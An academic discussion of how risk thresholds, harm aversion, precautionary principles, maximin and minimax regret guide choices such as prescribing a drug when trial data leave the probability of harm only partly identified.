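A series of acts can have a high probability of causing harm even when each act has a low one. Suppose an agent performs 100 acts, each with a 0.01 chance of harming someone. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A threshold of 0.01 per act permits each act, but a threshold of 0.05 for the whole series forbids the series. Without independence, the probability of at least one harm can differ. It is 1% if the harms all occur together or not at all, and 100% if no two can occur together. The expected number of harms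 is one in every case.

### Budgets, separate choices and weights

An obvious repair is to apply the threshold to the agent's total risk over a lifetime, so that each risky act uses up part of a fixed budget. With a lifetime budget of 0.05, an agent who expects to perform 100 independent acts could take a risk of only about 0.0005 on each.

Huemer tests this idea on criminal courts. Suppose that punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong above a risk of t, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of t. If t is 0.05, about 1,026 convictions at that limit would use up the budget, even though each carries very little risk, and a large country convicts far more people than that. If each juror instead has a personal budget, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. Someone who has already helped convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence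 might have to demand near-certainty next time, while a first-time juror would not. Tarsney likewise finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, merely because the other has used up more of her "moral risk budget".

A different repair limits the risk to each person but not the total risk. Courts could then punish some innocent people every year, provided that no particular defendant had too high a chance of being wrongly punished. The cap ε on counterfactual harm H is a limit of this kind if H is each patient's probability of being harmed, since it doesn't limit how many patients are treated. Huemer objects that an agent can satisfy such a limit while making a catastrophe certain, by spreading the risk over many people. In his example, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer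 pick one of ten cities at random and killing its million inhabitants. A per-person limit of 10% forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

Tarsney keeps the threshold for single choices but does not apply it to combinations of them. You may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second, so you may shoot both, even with one bullet, because you are still making two decisions. But if separate shots are impossible and the only way to save the twenty people is a bullet that kills both skiers, you have only one choice. Its risk is above the threshold, so you must let all twenty die. Tarsney accepts this result as a drawback of his view, but thinks that every other defense of absolutism has drawbacks at least as serious.

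Some absolutists would limit the constraint to intentional harm, hoping that people can at least be sure of their own intentions. This doesn't help with the skiers, since you would shoot them intentionally and still not know whether they were innocent. It is also too permissive for a doctor prescribing a drug. She never intends the deaths the drug causes, so the constraint would not apply to her at any value of H.

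Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. Certainly breaking a constraint has a finite weight W against an act, and a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. There is no threshold, and the agent acts if the expected good outweighs the total weight against the act. The net value N(H) from harm aversion has this structure, with a weight of 1 + λ on each unit of harm. When acts are independent and their values add up, two acts that are each worth performing are also worth performing together, so the conflict between the skiers disappears. A hundred acts that each have a 0.01 chance of harm count together as one expected harm, which is weighted by 1 + λ and compared with their combined benefits.

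The drawback is that enough benefit can justify any harm, and Tarsney thinks that such a view gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. If an absolutist keeps the form of the rule but sets W to infinity, every act with any chance of harm has an infinitely bad expected value, and the agent again tolerates no risk. The drawback may be acceptable to a harm-averse agent with a finite λ, who gives harm more weight than benefit but accepts that enough benefit can compensate for it. But even a finite λ can lead to paralysis once the agent counts the distant effects of its acts.

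### Doing harm, allowing harm and the paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, begin from two common beliefs. The first, the doctrine of doing and allowing, holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against letting an equal harm happen. It helps explain why you may not drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five others before the tide drowns them. But it doesn't fully explain this, because driving on would also actively save the five. The explanation also needs the second belief, a harm-benefit asymmetry, which holds that the reasons against harming are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. The harm aversion λ is a numerical version of this asymmetry.

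MacAskill and Mogensen argue that bringing about a benefit yourself carries no extra weight compared with letting it happen. In their example, you have one vial of medicine, and you can use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five people whom you can't reach. Clearly you should hand it over. They therefore reject the suggestion that doing good is better than letting good happen by as much as doing harm is worse than letting harm happen. Such a matching asymmetry might have cancelled the effect.

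Their argument then has four steps:

1. Almost anything you do has vast unforeseeable effects, which harm many people and benefit many others.
2. You have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these effects.
3. Harm that you do counts for more than benefit that you bring about, and for more than harm that you merely allow.
4. If you do as little as possible, you merely allow what happens.

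Harm aversion implies that an agent should do as little as possible. Suppose the agent values each life saved at 1 and each death it causes at −(1 + λ), and that the hidden effects of a drive to the supermarket will kill n people and save n others. The value of the trip is then n − (1 + λ)n, or −λn. With λ = 2 and n = 100, the trip is as bad as losing 200 lives. If λ is zero, the deaths and rescues cancel. The agent can be paralysed in this way even when it knows the exact probability of harm, rather than only an interval.

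The first step rests on reproductive biology. Driving to the shop slightly delays other motorists, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures of three or four accidents in an American driver's lifetime and three fatal accidents in every 1,000. So roughly one in a hundred of the drivers born because of the delay will be in a fatal crash, and they will also have children who drive. The drivers who would have been born instead would have had crashes too, so the benefits are as numerous as the harms. The first two steps are therefore hard to deny as statements of fact.

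In 2000, James Lenman defended the view that effects nobody can foresee don't matter morally, but MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no sensible line separates the foreseeable from the unforeseeable. If the line were a fixed probability, an agent could ignore any chance just below it, whether it was a chance of killing one person or a million. Another reply is that the later drivers do the harm, not you. But most people think it is wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though he does the killing and even if he would otherwise buy them from a competitor.

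The most promising objection to the third step is that nobody can complain about your drive in advance, because it is as likely to help any particular person as to harm them. It therefore leaves no one worse off in expectation and leaves you better off. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with an example from Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance would improve everyone's chances of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

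That intuition is too weak for their argument. Towns run ambulances knowing that, over the years, some will hit pedestrians, and they justify this by pointing out that ambulances improve everyone's chances. Someone who accepts that justification is judging harm by each person's expected outcome, not by whether anyone ends up worse off than he would otherwise have been. Judging harm this way defeats the paralysis argument, but it also means giving up aversion to counterfactual harm.

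The fourth step is more doubtful. Staying at home also changes the traffic, and hence who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss Jonathan Bennett's analysis, on which you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Keeping still rules out nearly all of them, so you make happen whatever depends on your keeping still. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole future history may depend on your stillness even if no single death in it does. They also give counterexamples to Bennett's analysis, though they say they are "not totally confident" that the argument supports immobility.

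The sum −λn measures harm against a default of staying at home. If driving is the default, staying at home also comes out at −λn, because it kills n people who would have lived and saves n others. The same thing happened with the two identical pills, where a cap tied the hospital to whichever pill it bought first. The paralysis comes from the choice of default together with the extra weight on harm. An agent with no reason to privilege inaction has no reason to stay at home, but it then needs another account of what to measure harm against.

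MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a response that keeps the asymmetries. The argument assumes that the good an agent aims at is small and near-term, so the hidden effects outweigh it. Work to prevent human extinction aims at a good on the same scale as those effects, so it may be permissible. This response is still very demanding, because any act outside such a project remains wrong. The expected good must also exceed all the extra weight given to the harms that the work leads to, and those harms also grow with the length of the future.

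### Precaution when every option is risky

Precautionary principles apply the same preference for inaction to public policy. Strong versions require regulators to block any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects, but people it would have saved may die.

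In the 0.49/0.21 trial, withholding the drug leads to at least 28 more deaths per 100 patients. If the regulator counts withholding as an act and applies a strict cap of 0.05 to both options, neither is permitted. The cap can select an option only if deaths from withholding count differently from deaths from the drug. A strong precautionary principle therefore needs the distinction between doing and allowing, or something like it, to recommend anything. A regulator is badly placed to rely on that distinction because its job is to decide what people may take.

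In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defends precaution by limiting when it applies. He starts from John Rawls's conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The agent must have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes and must care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must risk unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, so that wild speculation doesn't trigger the rule.

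The conditions exclude many of the cases that count against the stronger principle. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, the agent has no reliable probabilities over the interval for H, but withholding the drug guarantees a survival rate of only 21%. A patient or regulator can't be indifferent to another 28 survivors in every 100, so the case for precaution fails there. With the identical pills, switching gains nothing, and the interval includes the disastrous possibility that the new pill harms half of all patients. Anyone who knows the chemistry can dismiss that possibility, so the realism requirement excludes this case. A drug that shortens colds by a day and might, for all anyone knows, kill one patient in fifty would satisfy every condition, and refusing it seems right.

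Gardiner's principle is weak because it depends mostly on judgements about which outcomes are realistic and which gains are negligible. Calling an outcome unrealistic is a claim about its probability, which the agent was supposed not to know. Many treatments fall between the cold remedy and the life-saving drug, with moderate benefits and wide harm intervals, and for these it may be unclear whether the principle's conditions are met.

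### A threshold on an interval

Most of these moral theories assume that the agent has a single probability. Huemer's p is the probability given the agent's evidence, and MacAskill and Mogensen weight each outcome by its subjective probability. Lazar and Graham (2021) look for necessary and sufficient conditions for an act to be permissible given the agent's beliefs, and they follow the convention of using "risk" only for choices with sharp probabilities. A deontologist needs an additional rule to apply a threshold t to a harm interval [L, U].

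The strict cap requires U to be at most t, while the lenient cap requires only that L be at most t. A deontologist could also use the whole interval. The act is then permissible if U is at most t, wrong if L is above t, and otherwise neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong. This last rule is the most faithful to the evidence, but in the third case it gives no guidance to the doctor, who still has to either prescribe the drug or not.

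Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, killing a patient is worse than letting one die, so a death counts for more if the doctor causes it. At λ = 2, it counts three times as much as a life saved. This seems to favour U, because wrongly prescribing the drug is then a worse mistake than wrongly withholding it, and the agent should guard against the worse mistake. But a threshold on U is much stricter than this extra weight, because it can forbid the drug whatever the benefits.

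Which end of the interval an agent uses also affects how risks accumulate. Suppose each of 100 acts has a harm interval of [0, 0.01]. If the harms are independent once the true rate is fixed, the probability of at least one harm lies between 0 and 0.63. An agent that uses only L assigns zero risk to each act and to the whole series, so it avoids Jackson and Smith's contradiction but prohibits none of the acts. An agent that uses U still faces the contradiction in full, and a lifetime budget makes matters worse. A single switch between the identical pills, with a U of 0.5, would use up any budget below one half without harming anybody.

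When all 100 people take the same drug, their risks share an unknown cause. Suppose, to simplify, that the drug harms either nobody or 2% of patients, and that the two are equally likely. Each patient's chance of harm is then 0.01. The chance that at least one of the 100 is harmed is about 43%, compared with 63% if the risks were independent, because there is a 50% chance that the drug harms nobody. If it harms 2% of patients, the expected number harmed is two. An agent that considers only the chance of some harm would judge this drug safer than 100 independent risks of 0.01, although the expected number harmed is one in both cases.

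With trial data alone, the interval's upper bound, U, is below 0.5 for every treatment with a positive average effect, so every probability in the interval falls below the threshold in Tarsney's minimum standard. Stochastic dominance, in its simple form, would therefore never rule out a treatment that helps on average, and any stricter prohibition has to come from another moral principle.

Weighing risks, as Huemer does, resolves the conflict between single acts and series of acts. But the weight against an act still depends on the probability of harm, H, which the agent knows only as an interval.

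If an act's wrongness depends on what actually happens, ignorance can't make it wrong. A doctor whose patient dies of the drug has done something objectively wrong, though her ignorance may excuse her, and a doctor whose patient lives has done nothing wrong. This view gives a doctor no guidance when she is deciding whether to prescribe. If wrongness depends instead on the agent's evidence, ignorance can make an act wrong. Tarsney mentions a proposal by Yoaav Isaacs that an agent may take a morally risky option only if she knows that it doesn't break a constraint. If the constraint is against causing a patient's death, a doctor with an interval from 0 to 0.21 doesn't know that the drug won't break it, so prescribing it would be wrong even if H is in fact zero.

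Such a rule makes sense when the agent could easily find out. Someone who fires into a bush without checking for people behind it acts wrongly even if nobody is there, because checking would have taken almost no effort. But no randomised trial can show how potential outcomes are paired within each patient, so a doctor can't meet a duty to find out by running a better trial. A ban on acting without that knowledge would keep the drug from every future patient.

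## Maximin and the choice of benchmark

Maximin picks the option whose lowest possible expected welfare is highest. It therefore takes account of how many people an act would help, which a cap on harm does not. The statistician Abraham Wald made the rule central to his 1950 theory of statistical decisions. He stated it in terms of loss, so the decision maker picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest.

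### Many priors instead of one

In standard decision theory, the agent assigns one probability distribution, called a prior, to whatever it is uncertain about. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximin from weaker conditions on preferences, which allow the agent to have a set of priors. One of these conditions, the axiom of uncertainty aversion, expresses a dislike of ambiguity. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either.

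Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and an agent is indifferent between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing black. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, its chance of winning is one half whatever the ratio. An agent with a single prior gains nothing from the coin. An uncertainty-averse agent may prefer the coin toss to either bet, because the toss removes the ambiguity.

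Gilboa and Schmeidler also weaken the usual independence axiom. Their version, certainty-independence, requires only that the ranking of two options stay the same when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with an option that has the same result in every state. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms imply that the agent acts as if it had a convex set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.

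A harm interval provides such a set. A trial fixes p1 and p0, so each H between L and U gives one distribution over the four types of person. The value of acting, p1 − λH, is lowest when H = U, and the value of not acting is p0. The maximin agent therefore acts only if p1 − λU is at least p0, which rearranges to

τ ≥ λU.

In the 0.49/0.21 trial with λ = 2, the agent withholds the drug because λU, at 0.42, exceeds τ, at 0.28. Equivalently, the drug's worst value is 0.49 − 0.42 = 0.07, while withholding it is worth 0.21. The drug passes for any λ up to about 1.33.

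Since U is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, the test can be written in terms of ratios. If U = p0, the condition τ ≥ λU becomes p1 ≥ (1 + λ)p0. If U = 1 − p1, it becomes 1 − p0 ≥ (1 + λ)(1 − p1). With λ = 2, the agent treats if the drug at least triples the survival rate or cuts the death rate to a third or less. The drug in the trial meets neither condition, since it multiplies survival by 2.33 and cuts deaths only from 79% to 51%. A drug that raises survival from 10% to 90% passes easily.

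Under maximin, an agent acts only when acting is justified at every H in the interval. The agent therefore treats the cases that Watson and Beckers call undecided as if the evidence had ruled out acting. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on sets of priors, distinguishes what the evidence settles from what to choose when it settles nothing. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, neither giving nor withholding the drug is objectively rational at λ = 2, since each is better at some values of H. Maximin still gives an answer, and in undecided cases where the alternative is not acting, the answer is always not to act.

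### Why inaction looks safe

Withholding the drug is worth exactly 0.21 whatever H is, because the agent measures harm against the default of not acting. Of the 79 patients in 100 who die untreated, the drug would have saved between 28 and 49, but none of them counts as harmed. The ambiguity about how potential outcomes pair up therefore affects only the value of giving the drug, and maximin penalises that option for it.

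Splitting the patients between the two options doesn't help either. The coin toss works in the urn example because one bet does well exactly when the other does badly. Withholding the drug has the same value at every H, so it can't offset the low values of treatment. If the agent treats half the patients, its worst value is 0.14, halfway between 0.07 for treating everyone and 0.21 for treating nobody.

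Now suppose that treatment is the default, perhaps because the drug is already standard care. Withholding it then harms the people it would have helped, whose share is B. Treating is worth p1, and withholding is worth p0 − λB. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, B lies between 0.28 and 0.49, so at λ = 2 withholding is worth between −0.77 and −0.35, while treating is worth 0.49. The agent therefore gives the drug, and the choice no longer depends on where B lies in its interval.

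This default favours treatments already in use, bad as well as good. If a drug lowers survival from 50% to 40% and withholding it is the default, no harm-averse agent has reason to give it. But if doctors already give it to everyone, stopping could harm up to 40 patients in 100, all those who survive on it. The worst value of stopping is then 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30, compared with 0.40 for carrying on, so a maximin agent would keep prescribing the drug even though at least ten in every 100 patients die because of it.

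An agent could also use no default and penalize each option for the people who would have done better under the other. Treating is then worth p1 − λH and not treating is worth p0 − λB. The difference is τ + λ(B − H), which equals (1 + λ)τ because B − H = τ. This doesn't depend on the unknown H, so the agent treats whenever the average effect is positive, as it would without harm aversion. The caution in the rule τ ≥ λU therefore depends entirely on taking one option as the default.

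### Measuring losses against never or always treating

A decision maker can change the benchmark without changing what counts as harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues study rules that minimise the worst-case loss relative to a fixed benchmark policy, such as treating nobody or everybody. Their results for these two benchmarks follow from the net value N(H) when λ > 0, with u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + λ as before.

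If the benchmark is never treating, an agent that withholds the drug loses nothing relative to it. An agent that treats loses −N(H) = λH − τ, which is largest at H = U. The worst loss from treating is no larger than the loss from withholding only if λU − τ ≤ 0, so the rule is again τ ≥ λU.

If the benchmark is always treating, an agent that treats loses nothing. An agent that withholds the drug loses N(H), which is largest at H = L, where it equals τ − λL. When τ is positive, L is zero and the largest loss is τ, so the agent treats. When τ is negative, L is −τ and the largest loss is (1 + λ)τ. This is negative, so withholding beats the benchmark even in its worst case, and the agent withholds. When τ is zero, the two options tie and the agent treats.

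This second rule does not depend on the harm aversion λ, so an agent with λ = 100 would give the drug in the 0.49/0.21 trial, just as an agent that only counts survivors would. Measuring losses against never treating puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat, and measuring them against always treating puts it on whoever wants to withhold treatment, much as the strict and lenient caps do. A third benchmark is the best policy for each possible H, which gives minimax regret.

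Ben-Michael and colleagues show that maximin can match either of these rules, depending on the utilities assigned to patients who go untreated. Suppose the agent replaces its penalty of λ for each patient harmed with a credit of λ for each patient it spares from harm. Giving the drug is then worth p1, and withholding it is worth p0 + λH. The difference is still τ − λH, so an agent that knew H would make the same choice under either accounting. At H = 0.18, for instance, both accountings favour withholding by 0.08.

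If the agent knows only the interval, its maximin choice depends on whether it penalizes the drug for possible harm or credits withholding for avoiding it. With the penalty, the drug's worst value is 0.07 and withholding is worth 0.21, so the agent withholds the drug. With the credit, the drug is worth 0.49 and the worst value of withholding is 0.21, since the drug might have harmed no one, so the agent gives the drug. The agent considers harm equally bad in both cases and only attaches the uncertain term to a different option. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to derive maximin from harm aversion alone.

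The table applies these rules at λ = 2. The first two decision columns use the ordinary definition of harm, and the last makes treatment the default.

| p1 | p0 | τ | λU | Worst loss against never treating | Worst loss against always treating | Maximin with treatment as default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 | treat | treat | treat |
| 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 | withhold | treat | treat |
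| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | withhold | tie | treat |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 1.00 | withhold | withhold | treat |

The third row is the case of the two identical pills. Under maximin, the hospital stays with whichever pill it treats as the default, as it did under the strict cap.

Without a trial, the choice of benchmark matters even to an agent with no harm aversion. D'Adamo (2021), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, distinguishes maximin welfare, which compares the lowest possible outcomes of the options, from maximin impact, which uses the lowest possible gain from treating. Without their trial, Mueller and Pearl's survey puts p1 between 0.49 and 0.79 and p0 between 0.21 and 0.91. An agent using maximin welfare compares 0.49 with 0.21 and gives the drug. Under maximin impact, the agent withholds it because the lowest possible average effect is 0.49 − 0.91 = −0.42. D'Adamo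 shows that the two criteria coincide when the data identify the average outcome without treatment. A trial identifies that average, so the harm-averse agent with an inaction default needs only one of the criteria.

### When maximin ignores the data

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo, using data that may not reveal which is better even in unlimited amounts. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin rule, which seems to be a decisive objection to maximin. In their main example, a government has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and assumes that the policy has similar effects in similar countries. However good those estimates look, the government can follow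 maximin and never adopt the policy.

The theorem has two assumptions:

1. In at least one possible state of the world, the new policy is no better than the status quo.
2. The lowest possible welfare under the status quo is the same whether one considers every possible state or only the states in which the new policy is no better.

In any state where the new policy is no better than the status quo, adopting it can't raise welfare, so no plan for turning data into decisions does better than the status quo there. Any plan's worst-case welfare is therefore at most the lowest welfare of the status quo across those states. By the second assumption, never adopting the policy guarantees exactly that amount. This proof doesn't use the model's assumption that estimates are normally distributed.

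The second assumption fails when the status quo has its worst outcome only where the new policy would do better. For example, a disease might have a mild strain, which 90% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on a drug, and a severe strain, which 10% survive untreated and 70% survive on the drug. Untreated survival can fall to 10%, but only with the severe strain, where the drug helps. Always treating guarantees 70% survival and never treating guarantees only 10%, so never treating is not a maximin rule.

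The theorem does not depend on partial identification. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that Charles Manski proved a similar result in 2004 for an innovation whose average effect the data do identify. Suppose doctors know that 21% of patients survive untreated, and plan to adopt a new drug if at least 490 of 1,000 trial patients survive on it. If the drug's true survival rate is 20%, the chance of such a result is below one in 10⁹⁰ but not zero, so the plan's expected survival rate is very slightly below 21%. Never adopting the drug guarantees exactly 21%, so maximin ranks it above the plan, even for an agent with λ = 0. If the survival rate without the drug is also unknown, the worst case for that agent is a disease that kills everyone, with or without the drug. Every plan then has a worst case of zero, so maximin ranks them all equally.

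The harm-averse rule τ ≥ λU does respond to data, because the agent applies it after the trial, taking p1 and p0 from the results and assuming the worst only about H. Survival rates of 95% and 80% lead the agent to treat, and rates of 49% and 21% lead it to withhold. If the agent instead chose a complete plan before the trial, and judged each plan by its worst case over all possible p1, p0 and H, the theorem would apply to it too. Never treating would again be a maximin plan, even if the trial then showed that nearly everyone survives on the drug.

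Real trials are finite, so an agent never knows p1 and p0 exactly. For such problems, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, propose a compromise in which the agent takes the worst case over quantities that no amount of data could identify and averages over those that can be estimated, but only imprecisely. Here the agent would draw many pairs of p1 and p0 that are plausible given the trial results, calculate τ − λU for each pair, and treat if the average is at least zero.

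Averaging U over many draws can give a different result from inserting the estimates into the rule. Because U is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, its average is never above its value at the average p1 and p0, and it can be lower when p0 is close to 1 − p1. Averaging then makes the agent slightly more willing to treat. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, p0 is 0.21 and 1 − p1 is 0.51, about fifteen standard errors apart, so both methods give practically the same answer.

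### The case for maximin and the charge of overcaution

Maximin guarantees that an agent following τ ≥ λU never does worse, by its own harm-averse standard, than if it had treated nobody, whatever the value of H. A hospital that has to answer to the patients it treats may want that guarantee, particularly if nobody will ever observe H and correct a mistake.

The rule also doesn't require a prior that the data could never test. Christensen and colleagues point out that a prior over a partially identified quantity affects the decision even with unlimited data. In the 0.49/0.21 trial at λ = 2, the decision would depend on whether the agent's prior mean for H was below 0.14, however large the trial. Someone who thinks any such number is made up has a reason to prefer a rule that doesn't need one.

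However, the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler imply only that the agent acts as if it had some set of priors, not that the set must cover the whole harm interval. An agent that dislikes ambiguity may still find it far-fetched that the drug kills every patient who would have lived without it, and restrict its set to values of H up to 0.10. The worst value of the drug is then 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29, so the agent gives the drug. The rule is so cautious because it uses the whole interval.

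Admissibility does not justify maximin either. A rule is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their setting, every rule is admissible as long as the data can leave the sign of the effect undetermined. This includes absurd rules, such as adopting the policy only when the estimates look terrible.

The charge of overcaution goes back at least to Leonard Savage's 1951 criticism of Wald's theory, and Manski revived it in his work on treatment choice. They object that the agent gives up large and likely gains to avoid a loss in some extreme state, even when there is little reason to believe that state is the true one. D'Adamo quotes the statistician James Berger, who calls using the minimax principle for actual decisions "definitely suspect". D'Adamo also applies maximin welfare and maximin impact to data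 from a large American study of subsidised job training, and both rules assign training to nobody.

Even mild harm aversion can produce this caution. Ben-Michael and colleagues give an example in which the benefit and harm of a treatment vary with one characteristic of the patient. They set the gain from helping someone at 0.8 and the loss from harming someone at 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.25. Treatment raises the chance of a good outcome for most patients, but maximin with the never-treat benchmark leaves many of them untreated, including many whom an agent with the same values and full knowledge of H would treat.

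In their study of right heart catheterisation, the procedure raises mortality on average but may help some patients. A simple rule that maximises expected survival gives a harmful procedure to at most 6% of patients, but may withhold a useful one from more than 18%. Policies that weigh harm heavily use the procedure rarely. They lower the 6% bound but have higher expected mortality than the simple rule, though still lower than giving everyone the procedure.

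In the 0.49/0.21 trial, the maximin agent with λ = 2 withholds the drug even though its own preferences favour giving it at any H below 0.14. Maximin ignores how plausible these lower values of H are, and for many drugs they are much more plausible than the extreme case. The guarantee is therefore worth the forgone benefit mainly when the agent has good reason to take the top of the interval seriously and a reason other than habit for treating inaction as the default.

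### Worst-case planning over many steps

Doctors often make a series of decisions for the same patient, each depending on how the patient has responded so far. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. At every step, the system is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the two together determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. Given a record of one patient's treatment, one can ask how that patient would have fared under different actions.

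The record and the transition probabilities do not determine this, for the same reason that a trial does not determine H. In the 0.49/0.21 example, if a patient went untreated and died, the chance that the drug would have saved him is B divided by 0.79, which lies between 35% and 62%. If he went untreated and lived, the chance that he would also have lived on the drug could be anything from 0 to 100%. In a longer treatment history, such an interval can arise at every step.

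In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derive formulas for these intervals and plan against the worst case. Their method, robust value iteration, works backwards from the last step. For each state, it finds the action with the highest expected reward when the transition probabilities take their least favourable values within the intervals. It then uses that reward as the value of reaching the state when it repeats the calculation one step earlier. Under the true causal model, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as its calculated worst case.

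Pessimism can accumulate in such a plan because the calculation chooses the least favourable probabilities afresh at each step, although a single causal model governs the whole history. Suppose that each of two doses has a probability of harm between 0 and 0.2, and that the two probabilities must add up to 0.2. A planner that uses only the separate intervals will assume 0.2 for both doses, and so overestimate the expected harm by a factor of two. The guarantee still holds, because the real situation cannot be worse than the plan assumes, but the plan may be more cautious than maximin requires.

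*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain. The planner sets a target for the expected reward, instead of seeking the highest worst-case reward, and looks for a policy that meets the target under every admissible model. Among such policies, the planner chooses one that minimises the largest number of changes to the actions actually taken. In several simulated environments, the resulting policies closely matched those calculated from the exact counterfactual model.

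The observed history thus works like the default in the harm-averse rule, since the planner departs from it only as far as the target requires. With a low target, the planner may leave the original treatment unchanged even if a better one was available. If the target is too high for any policy to guarantee in the worst case, the planner must lower it or find assumptions that narrow the intervals.

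## Minimax regret and splitting between actions

An agent using minimax regret judges each option by how far it could fall short of the best one available, whereas an agent using maximin judges it by how badly it could turn out. The regret of an option at a given H is the value of the best option at that H minus the value of the option. The agent finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

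In the 0.49/0.21 trial with λ = 2, giving the drug is 0.28 better than withholding it if H is 0, and 0.14 worse if H is 0.21. The maximum regret is therefore 0.28 for withholding the drug and 0.14 for giving it, so a minimax-regret agent gives it, while a maximin agent with the same values withholds it.

### From Savage to treatment choice

Leonard Savage introduced regret in his 1951 criticism of Wald's theory. Half a century later, Charles Manski applied the minimax-regret criterion to treatments whose effects the data only partly reveal. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) argues again that researchers can usually get a single number for a policy's effect only by making assumptions that few people believe, or by estimating the effect for a group the policy maker doesn't care about. He would rather report an honest range and choose a policy given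 that range.

A planner with a credible probability distribution over the range could maximise expected welfare. Manski is concerned with planners who have no such distribution, and he recommends minimax regret for them because a policy with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal across all states". He mostly studies planners who add up everyone's welfare, but says the approach applies equally to other values. Harm aversion is one such value, with H as the unknown quantity.

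Manski notes that maximin and minimax regret coincide only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state. The trial doesn't meet that condition, because the best option is worth 0.49 if H is 0 but only 0.21 if H is 0.14 or more.

Minimax regret also avoids one of maximin's difficulties. A maximin agent could reverse its choice merely by crediting withholding for the harm it avoids, instead of penalising the drug for the harm it causes. Regret depends only on the difference between the two options at each H, which is N(H) either way. The choice of default still matters. If treatment is the default, withholding is the option that can cause harm, and a minimax-regret agent gives the drug at any λ.

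### Judging harm at the midpoint of its interval

Suppose the interval leaves the choice open, so that N(H) is positive at L and negative at U. Refusing to act then has its largest regret at L, where it equals τ − λL. Acting has its largest regret at U, where it equals λU − τ. The agent acts if the second number is no larger than the first, which gives

τ ≥ λ(L + U)/2.

The agent thus chooses as if H were the midpoint of its interval. This test also gives the right answer when the net value has the same sign at every H in the interval, because the midpoint is one of those values.

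The midpoint in the trial is 0.105, so the agent gives the drug at any λ up to 0.28/0.105, or about 2.67. This is twice the limit under maximin, which was about 1.33. The limit doubles in every trial with a positive average effect, because L is then zero and the midpoint is U/2. An agent that uses minimax regret with λ = 2 therefore makes the same choices as a maximin agent with λ = 1. It gives a drug that at least doubles the survival rate or at least halves the death rate. A maximin agent with λ = 2 requires the drug to at least triple the survival rate or cut the death rate to a third or less.

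Ben-Michael and colleagues reach this rule in a more general setting, where the agent can choose separately for each group of patients with the same characteristics. They state the result as separate inequalities for different kinds of group. For treatments without a cost, setting u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + λ in them gives the midpoint rule. In their invented example with λ = 0.25, where maximin was overcautious, the cut-offs under minimax regret came close to those of a fully informed agent.

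That success depends on where the true H lies, and the midpoint is not an estimate of H. The midpoint appears in the rule only because N(H) decreases linearly, so the possible losses at the two ends of the interval balance there. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, the midpoint happens to be close to 0.107, the value H would have if the two potential outcomes were independent. With survival rates of 95% and 80%, the midpoint is 0.025, but independence would give 0.04.

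A similar rule applies to outcomes with several ordered grades, such as poor, fair and excellent health. To calculate an average effect, a researcher must assign numbers to the grades, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, ask only whether treatment moves a person to a strictly better grade. They assign a gain to treating people who benefit in this sense and a loss to treating everyone else. Treating a group is then worthwhile if the share who benefit exceeds a threshold C, the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The data give only an interval for that share, and the policy with the smallest maximum regret treats a group if the interval's midpoint is above C.

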